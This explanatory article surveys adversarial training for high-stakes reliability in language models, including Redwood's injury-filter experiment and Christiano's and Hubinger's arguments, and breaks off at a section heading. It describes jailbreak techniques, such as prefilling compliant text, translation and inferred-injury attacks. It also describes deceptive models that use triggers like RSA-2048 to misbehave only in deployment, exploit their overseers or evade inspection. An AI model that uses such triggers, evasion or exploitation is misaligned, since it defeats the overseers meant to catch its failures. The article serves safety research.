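# Adversarial training against increasingly capable adversaries for high-stakes reliability in language models

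## What high-stakes reliability is and how adversarial training pursues it

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model more reliable by repeatedly searching for inputs on which it fails and training it on them. These inputs are called adversarial examples, and the person, program or other model that searches for them is called the adversary. Researchers developed the method in the 2010s for image classifiers, which are programs that assign a label to a picture, and have since adapted it to language models.

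Most work on adversarial training for language models aims to prevent jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A more demanding use is preventing failures so damaging that even one is too many. It is hard to tell whether training has achieved this. After several rounds, an adversary may find fewer failures because the model has fewer, or because the adversary does not search where the remaining ones are.

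### Settings where one failure is too many

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, defined a high-stakes setting by an average-case performance metric, which measures how well the system does its intended task, and a catastrophic failure, which is an output or action that must never occur in deployment. High-stakes reliability means avoiding even a single such failure while still doing the task well. The definition needs the performance metric because a system that refuses everything never fails catastrophically but is useless. In their test case, a story-writing system, the catastrophic failure was producing a sentence in which somebody gets hurt.

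The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the opposite case in *Low-stakes alignment*. Stakes are low when no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a long period counts. If the system starts to behave badly, its developers collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can gain or lose, k the number of decisions made before developers can retrain on the results, and T the total number of decisions. The low-stakes goal is to lose no more than an amount of order ρk√T compared with a system that always acts as intended. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the loss per decision shrinks towards zero as the system runs. But this guarantee is useful only while ρk, the damage a system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.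 If one action can do irreparable harm, ρ is enormous, and a guarantee about the long-run average does not prevent that harm.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in a million uses, which is to say that it behaves acceptably 99.9999% of the time. Over ten million uses the expected number of catastrophes is 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

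1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which here comes to about 99.995%. To bring that chance below 1% over the same ten million uses, p would have to fall to roughly one in a billion. And the developer may have no warning: a test on 100,000 typical inputs would show no failure at all about nine times in ten.

In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that academic work on adversarial robustness might report figures around 50%, whereas his group wanted as many "nines" as it could get, such as 99.9%, 99.99% or higher.

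Ordinary training corrects the failures that appear during training, but a catastrophic failure may not appear then. It may be rare, as in the calculation above, or it may depend on conditions missing from the training data, a mismatch known as distribution shift. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) gives an example where a model may refuse a harmful request wrapped in an elaborate attack, then comply when the same request is translated into a less common language or put in the past tense. Someone may also provoke the failure on purpose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on production models from seven companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

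The p in the formula is an average over whatever inputs the model receives. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary uses may be nearly certain on the few inputs that trigger it, and a person who knows one of those inputs can use it immediately. So a low failure rate on ordinary traffic, even if measured correctly, does not imply a low failure rate against an adversary.

### The training loop

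Adversarial training tries to bring such failures into the training data before deployment does. The loop runs like this:

1. The developer trains a first model on ordinary labelled examples.
2. An adversary attacks that model, looking for inputs on which it produces something catastrophic or lets it through.
3. An overseer labels what the adversary brings back and confirms which candidates are true failures.
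4. The developer retrains the model on the ordinary data together with the confirmed failures, each paired with the right response.
5. The adversary attacks the retrained model, and the cycle starts again, preferably with a stronger adversary.

Without the fifth step, this procedure would just produce a longer list of test cases. Examples that broke the old model are a poor guide to where the new one is weak, so *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) generates a fresh pool of attacks against the latest version of its model in every round. Ziegler and colleagues, who used human attackers, went a little further by swapping in a partly retrained model midway through a round to get more varied examples.

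The labelling step rests on a large assumption, which Ziegler and colleagues state openly. They suppose that an oversight process can safely recognise a catastrophe in any new example during training, but may be too expensive to run on every example in deployment. People might closely examine a few tens of thousands of outputs, but not hundreds of millions. The developer would have no trustworthy labels to train on if the overseer could not recognise a catastrophe, and could skip the training if the overseer were cheap enough to check every output.

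In many real tasks, even a careful overseer would struggle to judge which decisions are good. In the interview, Filan gives the example of a robot hired as Amazon's chief executive. The company would have to reward it for decisions that raise long-run profit, but cannot tell which decisions those are. Ziegler treats this as a separate problem, which research on high-stakes reliability sets aside. A good result from the adversarial training loop therefore covers only catastrophes that overseers can recognise when they see them.

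### The objective in symbols

The loop is a practical approximation to an optimisation problem. The developer wants the parameters that achieve

min over θ of [ L(θ) + λ · max over x in A of H(x, θ) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. L(θ) is the task loss, which is low when the model does its intended job well on average. A is the set of inputs the adversary can produce, and x is one of them. H(x, θ) is the probability that a model with parameters θ responds to x with a catastrophic failure. The weight λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will trade for a better worst case. The maximum represents the adversary choosing the input most likely to cause a failure, and the minimum represents the developer changing the model in response so that even this input is less likely to cause one.

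Published versions differ in how they weight the worst cases. Akhondzadeh and colleagues start from a collection of harmful requests, find the worst rewording of each, and average over the requests. This average is milder than the single worst case in the formula above. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that uniform averaging can underweight rare examples with a high loss, which are the ones that matter when a single failure is too many. It proposes a training objective that gives them more weight.

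The task term varies too. Hu and colleagues and Akhondzadeh and colleagues both use a term that penalises the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour on harmless prompts. Without such a term, the easiest way for the model to eliminate the penalty for harmful answers is to refuse every request. Even with it, Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that training still causes some over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

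Nobody can compute the maximum because there are far too many possible texts to search. A real attack finds an input on which failure is fairly likely, but a worse one may exist, so the measured penalty is a lower bound on the true maximum. When a new round of attacks finds only mild failures, the true maximum may have dropped or the search may have missed it, and we can't tell which from the measured penalty alone.

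Early adversarial training for image classifiers mostly limited the adversary to tiny changes that left a picture's correct label the same. Ziegler and colleagues let the adversary write any text and aimed to eliminate one kind of failure. This makes A, the set of inputs the adversary may choose, vastly larger, and it means that somebody has to check whether each candidate really is a failure.

### What makes one adversary stronger than another

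How much a model learns from a round of adversarial training depends on the adversary. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail before release) regularly misses failures that appear later. Several factors determine an adversary's strength, and an adversary can have plenty of one but little of another.

An attacker who knows how the developer trained the defence, and against which attacks, can target what the training left out. Attacks designed or adjusted against a particular defence are called adaptive attacks.

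The adversary's access to the model also matters. A black-box adversary sees only the model's outputs, though more detailed outputs help it. The attackers whom Ziegler and colleagues hired saw a continuous score rather than just accept or reject, so they could tell whether an edit had brought them closer to success. A white-box adversary can inspect the model's internals, including gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would change the output, and activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to an answer. Some methods let the adversary alter activations directly instead of searching for words. Ziegler and colleagues also used gradients to help their human attackers, by highlighting the words to which the score was most sensitive. A separate tool suggested replacement words, ranked by how far each would lower the score.

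An adversary with more time can make more attempts, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ. A defence that stops 99% of attempts has about a 63% chance of failing at least once against an adversary who makes a hundred. However, Akhondzadeh and colleagues note that black-box attacks, and attacks that search over discrete words, have to evaluate many candidates, which is expensive in a training loop that must repeat the search every round. Developers are therefore tempted to train against adversaries that are cheaper and probably weaker than the ones their systems will meet.

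An adversary's success depends on skill as well as tools. Using the same interface as the contractors, one of the researchers took about an hour to find a far more blatant failure than most of theirs, and the paper attributes such differences partly to search strategy. A machine adversary can gain skill through training, so a model that has learned from earlier successful attacks should search better than one that works from general instructions.

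Finally, adversaries differ in how freely they can choose inputs. Ziegler and colleagues let their attackers write story continuations that the story-writing model itself would almost never have produced. They did this partly to get more data and partly because, if a future model were trying to evade its filter, it would not keep to its usual style. Testing the filter only on typical output would therefore miss the cases that matter.

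### Training a filter or training the model itself

Ziegler and colleagues adversarially trained a classifier, not the model that wrote the stories. The classifier scores each proposed continuation and serves as a filter. The system draws continuations until the filter accepts one, but if the filter rejects a hundred, the system outputs nothing. A filter's task is narrower than a generator's because it only has to accept or reject text. Its developer can also make it stricter without retraining, by lowering the score at which it rejects. However, filtering wastes drafts, including some harmless ones, and protects only the outputs that pass through the filter.

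Training the generating model instead removes the need to draw and discard answers, but what the model has to learn is less clearly defined. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it. The usual method trains the model to give a fixed refusal to each attacking prompt. Akhondzadeh and colleagues show that a model trained this way may almost always refuse when it writes the whole answer itself, yet still comply if an attacker supplies the first few words of a compliant answer. Fixed refusals teach the model how to begin an answer, but largely not how to continue one that has started badly. A test that looks only at ordinary replies will not reveal this weakness.

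### The basic measures

A filter's false negative rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. A developer can lower one rate by moving the threshold, but this raises the other, so neither is very informative alone.

The failure rate of the whole system also depends on how often the generator produces harmful drafts, so it differs from the filter's false negative rate. Suppose a filter misses 0.1% of harmful drafts and blocks 25% of harmless ones (the numbers are for illustration). On a prompt where 2% of the drafts are harmful, about 3 in 100,000 accepted outputs will be harmful. On a prompt where 90% are harmful, about 1.2% of accepted outputs will be, because the filter must reject many more harmful drafts before accepting one and could miss any of them. Ziegler and colleagues noticed this after they had labelled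 their test data and reweighted the results to estimate how often the whole filtered system would fail.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the adversary gets the failure it wants. An adversary with a hundred attempts at each task can succeed on most tasks even if most of its attempts fail, so the rate should be reported with its unit (attempts or tasks) and the number of attempts allowed per task.

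Because very low failure rates are hard to measure directly, Ziegler and colleagues proposed two proxies. The first is the failure rate on examples that an adversary has written to cause failures. This rate depends heavily on which model the adversary was attacking. On examples collected against the classifier under test, the false negative rate is always 100%, because the collectors keep only what that classifier accepted. The second proxy is the time an adversary needs to find a new failure. Its advantages are that it can be converted into money and can still distinguish two models when both make almost no mistakes on ordinary inputs. But it depends on the searchers as much as on the model, so it makes sense for comparing two models only if the same people attack both, with the same tools and the same definition of success.

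## Theoretical arguments for and against relying on an adversary

Christiano made the theoretical case for training against an adversary and much of the case against trusting the result. He proposed the method as a way to prevent catastrophic failures in 2016, described its main weakness in 2018, and revised the argument in 2019. In the interview with Filan, Ziegler credits him with separating the problem of judging a system's decisions from that of preventing catastrophic failures. Christiano's arguments about adversaries concern the second problem, so they mostly assume an overseer who can recognise a catastrophic failure.

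### Learning with catastrophes

In Christiano's 2016 model, "learning with catastrophes", an agent interacts with an environment over a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript τ of what the agent observed and did, and a reward r between 0 and 1. Christiano assumed an oracle that can correctly judge whether any transcript is catastrophic. The oracle might be a person if the agent is weak, but he thought that overseeing a powerful agent would require a team of people and AI systems more competent than the agent.

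Developers can show the oracle invented transcripts, so training can begin before the agent acts in the real world. The agent cannot consult the oracle during a real episode because there is no time to review each action. If even one transcript is catastrophic, the whole attempt has failed. Christiano judges a learning algorithm by its probability of catastrophic failure and by the total reward it earns if no catastrophe occurs.

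The proposal counts a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that it should have coped with them. One example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The proposal also assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. One reader pointed out that this is a strong assumption, because if the environment could do anything computable and the oracle looked only at outcomes, some environment would produce the bad outcome regardless of what the agent did. The oracle therefore has to judge the agent's decisions, or the proposal has to limit what the environment can do.

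With unlimited access to the oracle, the developer can solve the problem by running the agent in every possible environment before each real episode. If any run ends in catastrophe, the developer adds the transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and searches again. Christiano notes that this process must end if the agent is a competent learner, since the number of catastrophes it has to learn from is at most the time needed to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. A comment on *worst case thinking in ai alignment* similarly notes that brute-force search trivially satisfies a worst-case standard. However, the search takes exponentially long.

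Adversarial training replaces the exhaustive search with a second learner, B, which acts as the environment. B earns +1 when a game ends in catastrophe and −1 otherwise. After each catastrophe, the agent trains on the transcript. It moves on to a real episode only after N games in a row without a catastrophe.

Increasing the number of games, N, gives less assurance than it seems to, because extra games only measure more precisely how often the adversary, B, can cause a catastrophe. Christiano hoped that B would be good enough that if it could not cause a catastrophe, neither could the real environment. Even in 2016, he wrote that the approach had serious problems and that he did not expect it to work on its own.

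Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors* defends modeling the environment as an opponent, even though most of the world isn't trying to make a system fail. It argues that the decisions that matter may make up a tiny part of what a learner could encounter, so the learner may never get feedback on them unless something directs its attention to them. A proof that a system copes with adversarial errors also covers flaws that nobody has thought of.

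### Benign and malign failures

Christiano was mainly interested in malign failures, in which the system uses its intelligence to do something actively harmful. In a benign failure, the system handles an unfamiliar situation badly because it is incompetent. He said that focusing on malign failures, rather than hoping to eliminate every failure, was important to his optimism.

He argues that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors, can make part of a model intelligent only through what that part does on the training data. A malign failure must therefore use parts of the model that are already active during training but would produce different behaviour under other conditions. An overseer who understood those parts might spot the danger by studying the model on ordinary training data, without producing the input that triggers it.

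Christiano illustrates this with aliens who have bred humans to solve mathematical problems. If the aliens test only behaviour, they may conclude that humans will always solve any problem they are given. If they looked inside a human's head, they might find that humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

Christiano acknowledges that the boundary between the two kinds of failure is blurred. For example, a system might predict what a person wants and then search over all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the system will competently pursue something the person does not want. Christiano thought that training a system to be corrigible (roughly, to accept correction by people) might sharpen the boundary, but he called this hope highly speculative.

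*from barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* summarises two papers accepted for the January 2026 meeting of AAAI, an AI conference. The first proves lower bounds on how hard alignment is, even in favourable conditions. The second shows that corrigibility belongs to a narrow set of objectives that escape the main bound, and proves a limit on how often it can fail because of errors in learning or planning. This result is about the objective and doesn't show whether adversarial training would instil it in a language model.

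Concentrating on malign failures also leaves out some failures that high-stakes reliability is meant to prevent. The speeding car may have killed the pedestrian because it misread the road, which would be a benign failure in Christiano's sense but still a fatal one. The argument that dangerous machinery must show up during training does not apply to gaps in the car's competence.

### When each failure takes twice as long to find

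Christiano's main objection to his own proposal is that, however hard an adversary searches, it will probably miss something. To illustrate, he supposes that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A search of t seconds then finds

N = log₂ t

failures. After 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days, the adversary has found 20, and the developer has trained the model on all of them. Now suppose that a thousand copies of the system go into use for another 12 days. Together they accumulate about 2³⁰ seconds of experience, which is enough to reach the 30th failure, so deployment turns up ten failures that the adversary never saw. Doubling the original search to 24 days would have found only one of them. Finding all ten would have taken 1,024 times as long, or about 34 years.

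On these assumptions, adversarial training makes failures rarer. Before training, the first failure takes two seconds to appear. After training on 20 failures, the next takes 2²¹ seconds, or about 24 days. But a thousand copies running together would produce that failure in 35 minutes.

A faster adversary helps in the same limited way. If it searches k times as fast, it finds log₂ k more failures in the same period, which is one more for a doubling in speed and about ten more for a thousandfold increase. That would be enough for the deployment in the example, but if the system then ran a thousand times longer, the adversary would need to be another thousand times faster to keep up.

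All of this depends on the 2ᴺ rule, which Christiano assumes but does not measure. He supports it by claiming that nature is far more complex than any training procedure, so it will produce kinds of failure that the procedure cannot. The first AAAI paper reaches a loosely similar conclusion, that reward hacking is inevitable for agents with limited resources in large state spaces. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting flaws in how a system's developers measure success. But neither argument shows that each new failure takes twice as long to find as the one before. If each took the same additional time, doubling the search would double the number found. If there were only 25 failures in total, a search 32 times as long would find every one.

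The rule also assumes that the adversary must find each failure separately. Training on one failure may correct many related ones, so 20 discoveries could remove far more than 20 failures. The calculation also assumes that the adversary finds failures in the same order and at the same speed as they occur in the world. A good adversary looks where failures are likely, and could find some of them long before they would turn up by chance. How much these two effects help is an empirical question, but neither helps with a failure whose trigger the adversary cannot write down.

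### Inputs that nobody can construct

Evan Hubinger examines this problem in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), based on research he did at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance. He considers a deceptive model that behaves well during training but would behave differently in deployment. Such a model has reason to look for signs of whether it is in training or deployment.

Christiano gives the example of RSA-2048, a very large number published as part of a factoring challenge. It is the product of two primes that nobody has published. A model could behave well unless its input contained these two factors. The model could check them by multiplying them together, but an adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the failure in training. Someone may eventually publish the factors, which would then appear in the model's inputs during deployment.

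The same problem arises whenever a condition is easier to check than to produce. A model trained on web text could behave badly only when its input contained convincing evidence that the date was after the end of training. The model's condition might also be one that no input meets. With RSA-2048, some input is known to meet the condition because the number is not prime. For other conditions, the adversary could not establish that any such input exists.

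These inputs lie outside A, the set of inputs in the training objective that the adversary can produce. A more skilful adversary may forge a date convincingly, but a somewhat faster or more inventive one still will not be able to factor RSA-2048. Adversarial training can therefore continue until the adversary finds no more failures without changing how likely this kind of failure is.

Hubinger also considers a model with no trigger, which fails at random and very rarely. Suppose that it has behaved acceptably in m independent tests, under conditions identical to deployment, and that the developer began with no view about its failure rate (formally, a uniform prior). The probability of at least one failure in the next n uses is then

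n / (m + n + 1)

With as many tests as later uses, this is about one half. To get it below 1%, the developer needs roughly 99 times as many tests as uses. Even that modest assurance holds only if the model cannot tell tests from deployment, and a deceptive model would try to tell them apart.

### Relaxed adversarial training

Christiano's answer to the RSA-2048 problem was relaxed adversarial training, which makes the adversary's task easier. The adversary supplies a pseudo-input, which describes a situation, instead of a complete input. For example, it can supply "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048" without factoring the number. An overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in that situation, and training penalises the model if it would.

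According to Hubinger, Christiano wanted a standard of acceptable behaviour with two properties. People should be content with a model that always meets the standard and earns a high reward on average, and requiring a model to meet the standard should not make a hard task much harder. The standard allows honest mistakes and doing nothing of interest.

He also set two conditions on pseudo-inputs. It must remain easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on all of them, and if it behaves unacceptably on any, the adversary must be able to find one easily. These conditions are in tension, because giving the adversary more freedom to describe situations makes it easier to expose a bad model but also easier to wrongly fault a good one. For example, the adversary may fairly describe "an input that contains X", but not an input that would make the model want to kill everyone, because that description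 presupposes the failure and the model cannot avoid it.

Christiano connected the idea with formal verification, which tries to prove that no input makes a system fail. For an ordinary adversary, the corresponding proof would have to list every possible input and show that each one is safe, which would be far too long to write. If the adversary can attack with partial descriptions of inputs, the system has to withstand more attacks, but the proof can be much shorter because one argument can cover every input that fits a description. Latent adversarial training, in which the adversary alters a model's internal activations, is a related practical method.

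### Hubinger's version in symbols

Hubinger treats a pseudo-input as a condition that a real input either meets or fails to meet. His formulation uses these symbols:

- M is the model being trained, and x is a situation it might face.
- α is a pseudo-input, and α(x) means that x fits the description.
- C(M, x) means that M behaves unacceptably in x.
- x ∼ deploy means that x comes from the situations M will meet in deployment.
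- Amp(M) is an amplified version of M, a stronger overseer made by giving M extra help, which at first would include people.
- P_M is a probability estimate produced by Amp(M).
- Adv is the adversary, also built from Amp(M), which chooses α.

The penalty for the model is

L_M = P_M(α(x) | x ∼ deploy) × P_M(C(M, x) | α(x), x ∼ deploy)

The first factor is the estimated probability that a situation fitting the description α will arise. The second is the probability that the model will behave unacceptably in that situation. The adversary looks for the α that maximizes their product. Suppose one input in a million will contain the factors of RSA-2048 and the model would misbehave on 90% of those. The penalty is 0.000001 × 0.9, or nine in ten million.

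If the estimates are correct, the product cannot exceed the model's total probability of unacceptable behaviour, because it counts only failures that fit one description. It equals the total when α covers every failure. Weighting by likelihood also makes it less important to rule out unfair pseudo-inputs in advance, since a far-fetched description gets little weight. The formula in the first section, by contrast, selects the single worst input, however unlikely it is.

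Nothing in this formulation makes the underlying problem disappear. The adversary could offer the description "an input on which M behaves unacceptably", which makes the second factor 1 and leaves the estimator to work out the first. Either the adversary discovers what would make the model fail or the estimator does. Hubinger lists four things that must hold for a chosen risk limit ε:

1. When the estimator puts the risk of unacceptable behaviour below ε, the true risk is below ε.
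2. For any model whose risk exceeds ε, some description exists that would convince the estimator of it.
3. The adversary can find such a description without great difficulty.
4. Training can find a good model without great difficulty, and the estimator can be confident that this model is good.

Hubinger considers the fourth condition the hardest to meet. An estimator that is suspicious by default needs only a plausible hint to withhold approval from a bad model, which makes the second and third conditions easier to meet. But it must also become highly confident in a good model before approving it, which requires understanding the model's internals. Hubinger concludes that the overseer must know more about the model than the model knows about itself, and he writes that the approach seems to have little chance of working without methods for achieving this.

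Because the overseer is built from the model it oversees, a badly flawed model could corrupt its own inspection. Hubinger suggests using an earlier version that the developers trust as the overseer. If a later version behaves unacceptably, they can search the saved versions in between for the point where the problem began and retrain from just before it. This works only if the model cannot learn to deceive the older overseer between inspections.

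Hubinger hoped the proposal could work without recognising every form of deception. Training might instead enforce an easier-to-verify property that rules deception out, such as myopia, which roughly means that the model pursues its immediate objective without regard to longer-term consequences. By 2020 he was combining relaxed adversarial training with amplification in larger alignment proposals.

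### Knowing that the search is complete

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted that an adversary with enough additional information might find every failure, but objected that developers would have great difficulty knowing that it had. They need a strong argument that the search missed nothing, and a search that finds no failures does not provide one.

Shah also doubted that verification could make up for an adversary's shortcomings. Most verification methods assume that behaviour can be checked against a precise specification quickly and without limit, but judging whether an AI system has behaved acceptably takes substantial resources. He expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more checks than training, and he expected the ratio to grow as the environment became more complex. Christiano replied that this might not hold in general. Verification might add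 little to the total resources needed if the task takes almost all of the model's capacity and the required property is easy to satisfy, meaning that some model close to any given model has it.

Shah had also read the argument about malign failures as assuming that models generalise poorly outside their training data. Christiano replied that he meant only that the intelligent parts of a model must do something during training, and that they may well act intelligently elsewhere too.

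Both replies are reasonable, but neither gives developers a way to know that a search was complete. The first would make a guarantee easier to obtain if somebody could write down the property to check, and the second helps an inspector decide where to look. Christiano accepted Shah's central point in his 2018 argument, where he expected an adversary to miss some failures however hard it searched. Finding nothing is better evidence of reliability when the adversary is stronger, but the model could still fail on inputs that neither a stronger nor a weaker adversary can construct.

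Christiano still targeted the worst case. In a later account of his research method, he defined egregious misalignment as a system strategically deceiving its developers and resisting their attempts to correct it. He thought it should be possible to avoid this whatever the empirical facts about neural networks.

### Training on what inspection reveals

Inspecting a model's internals could expose a trigger that no adversary can produce. Christiano warned against lightly training away failures found this way. In a passage quoted in *low vs high stakes alignment*, he says that many generations of such training might leave only the failures that people cannot understand.

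Suppose that 10 out of 100 candidate models are dangerous and that inspection catches 9 of them. If the developers discard those 9, 91 models remain, of which 1 is dangerous. If they instead retrain the 9 until inspection finds nothing, the training might repair 6 and only make the problem in the other 3 harder to see. Then 4 of the 100 models would be dangerous, and all 4 would pass inspection. Christiano advises developers who are at all unsure of their methods to treat a potential catastrophe found by inspection as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

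Training harder against the same inspection tool could make this worse by putting more pressure on the model to pass inspection. Hubinger describes an especially awkward case in which the model has learned its own version of the overseer's standard. It could use that version to behave well, or to predict which bad behaviour the overseer would miss. One critic of Christiano's approach argued that a model might devote as little as 1% of its reasoning to whether to turn on its developers. The critic thought so small a share could be hidden in so many ways that only a complete understanding of the model's reasoning would reveal it, which current methods could not provide.

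### Robustness may lag behind capability

Relaxed adversarial training relies on the overseer improving as models do. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, questioned this in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many alignment methods use helper systems to train or check a main system. If the helpers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, the main system may learn to exploit them. FAR.AI expected helpers to remain exploitable even as their average performance improved.

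Its main evidence came from the board game Go. Researchers trained an adversary against the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary beat a superhuman version of KataGo 97% of the time. FAR.AI had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, because they are designed to withstand an opponent. Letting KataGo search further ahead made it harder to beat, but the attack still worked when the program examined up to ten million positions.

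Robust image classifiers have also been less accurate than less robust ones. One leading method could prove its answer correct for 77.8% of test pictures under tiny alterations. This fell to 54.6% when the permitted alterations were three times as large, though still invisible to people, which is below the 62% that an ordinary classifier had achieved on unaltered pictures in 2012. On unaltered pictures, the robust method scored only 84%, a level that less robust systems had reached four years earlier. A developer who chooses the most capable system available may therefore end up with one that is easier to exploit.

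In an essay, FAR.AI roughly estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it never would be. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller losses were still possible. These estimates are opinions, and the essay gives reasons to doubt them. Training on large general datasets before specialising makes image classifiers more robust. KataGo is also known to struggle with positions that require careful counting, so part of its vulnerability may come from a lack of skill that a more capable system would not have.

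The essay rated adversarial testing among the safer uses of a helper, because a system under test has no direct incentive to fool a helper that only evaluates it. Adversarial training feeds the helper's verdicts back into the model, which by the essay's own reasoning creates an incentive to exploit the helper. In a LessWrong discussion of reward models (helpers that score another system's outputs), one participant argued that a helper need not be robust to every input as long as its feedback has steered the main system to a good position. That is plausible while people can still recognise and correct the helper's errors. In Hubinger's scheme, the estimator has to judge situations that no one can produce, so people would have few chances to catch its mistakes. A stronger adversary aimed only at the main model would not expose them either, so the developers would need a second adversary to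 attack the estimator.

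## The 2022 injury-filter experiment with human adversaries

Early experiments on how much a language model learns from an adversary used people as the adversaries. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe. In each of three rounds, they collected 1,000 such messages and retrained the classifier on them. The workers' average score, out of five, fell from 4.56 in the first round to 1.6 in the third. It rose to 2.89 when workers could reply within a conversation, where an innocent-looking sentence can be cruel in context, even though the classifier had by then trained on all three rounds. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds on a task of judging whether a statement follows from a paragraph.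 Some workers wrote ordinary examples with no model to fool, some tried to fool a fixed model, and some tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. For the first four rounds, ordinary examples produced the most accurate model. After 20 rounds, the model trained on examples written against the retrained model made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary examples. But on two outside test sets, all the models did about equally well.

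Both experiments tried to improve average accuracy. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI alignment lab, wanted to eliminate one kind of failure altogether by building a story-writing system that would never describe a new injury, whatever text it had to continue. Ziegler and colleagues presented the results in 2022 at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Their filter was very reliable on ordinary stories, but about equally so before and after adversarial training. Contractors with the right tools needed 26 minutes on average to find a failure in the final version.

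### The task and the filter

The system received three sentences from a story (the prompt) and had to write one more (the completion). A completion counted as injurious if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an injury already in the prompt was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted. The team chose this task because people without special training can recognise an injury and fairly small models can perform the task acceptably. No computer program can check the answers, and Ziegler considered such a task more realistic than one with a formal rule.

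The generator was GPT-Neo-2.7B, an openly available language model that the team trained further on fan fiction. They used only a small part of a 300-gigabyte archive, taken in alphabetical order, so stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider were over-represented. Ziegler told Filan that this was an accident. He said that the test may have covered too narrow a range of injuries as a result, and that a weaker generator may have made it easier for filtered text to match the quality of unfiltered text.

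For the filter, the team trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with 304 million parameters, to estimate the probability that a completion was injurious. More than 100 people labelled the data, though 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Labellers could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the team treated "unsure" as "yes" during training to make the filter cautious.

Only about 2.4% of ordinary completions contained an injury, so a random sample would have given the filter few injuries to learn from. The team therefore searched the archive with handwritten rules, such as one that looked for the word "sliced" near a weapon and away from any food. This produced an initial training set of 166,210 snippets, each consisting of a prompt and its completion, and 10% of the completions contained an injury.

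### Three successive adversaries

In the first round, contractors wrote prompts and completions from scratch on a web page that showed the filter's estimated probability of injury. They could submit a snippet if the estimate was below 5% and they believed the snippet was injurious. The round added 1,492 training examples, and the labellers marked 46% of them as injurious.

Checking examples takes people far less time than writing them, so in the second round the team used GPT-3, a much larger language model made by OpenAI, to paraphrase the contractors' examples. The paraphrases changed names and details but were meant to keep the events. The team discarded any that the filter already rejected and kept sampling until each original had five to ten that got through. Labellers then checked the remaining paraphrases. This round added 12,514 examples, but only 21% were injurious.

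In the third round, contractors edited existing injurious snippets with the highlighting and word-replacement tools. A second language model supplied the suggested words. Ziegler and colleagues give a log of one attack, in which the score fell from 67% to 0.2% in 23 minutes. The attacker accepted a series of suggestions, then edited by hand so that the passage made sense. One manual edit raised the score from 0.6% to 7.2%, and further suggestions brought it down again. This round added 4,904 examples, 62% of them injurious.

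Many successful attacks left the reader to infer the injury. In one, two characters agree that a text about the weather will mean one of them has wounded an enemy, and the completion is a text forecasting snow.

To see what each round contributed, the team trained a baseline filter with no adversarial examples and another filter after adding each of three new sets. The team removed an ordinary snippet for each adversarial one it added, so every filter trained on 166,210 snippets and later filters could not do better just by having more data. The team trained each filter 25 times with different settings and kept the version that missed the fewest injuries.

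### Setting the threshold

The team wanted the filter to be as strict as possible without making the stories noticeably worse. To measure quality, contractors compared pairs of completions for the same prompt and chose the better one, with a tie counting as half a win for each. A 50% preference rate for filtered completions would mean that filtering did not reduce quality. The team chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for this rate stayed above 48%.

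The resulting thresholds lay between 0.17% and 0.21%, so the filter rejected any completion to which it assigned more than about a 1 in 500 chance of being injurious. A direct check on 5,000 prompts confirmed that filtering maintained quality. People preferred the filtered completions 49.2% to 49.6% of the time, give or take about 0.7 percentage points, even though any comparison in which the filter had rejected 100 drafts in a row automatically counted as a loss for the system.

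At this strict threshold, each filter blocked about a quarter of the harmless completions in the test set and, in use, rejected 50% to 60% of all drafts. Stories can tolerate so many rejections because a story can continue in many equally good ways. Ziegler expected such a strict threshold to cause a real loss of quality on tasks with fewer good answers. The quality measure was also fairly lenient, since contractors judged only whether a single sentence was coherent and made sense in the story.

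While collecting training examples, however, the team had counted any attack that scored below 5% as a success. The training data therefore included attacks that the finished filter's stricter threshold would have rejected, such as those that scored 3%. For the final evaluation, the team required the contractors to beat the stricter threshold.

### Failures on ordinary stories

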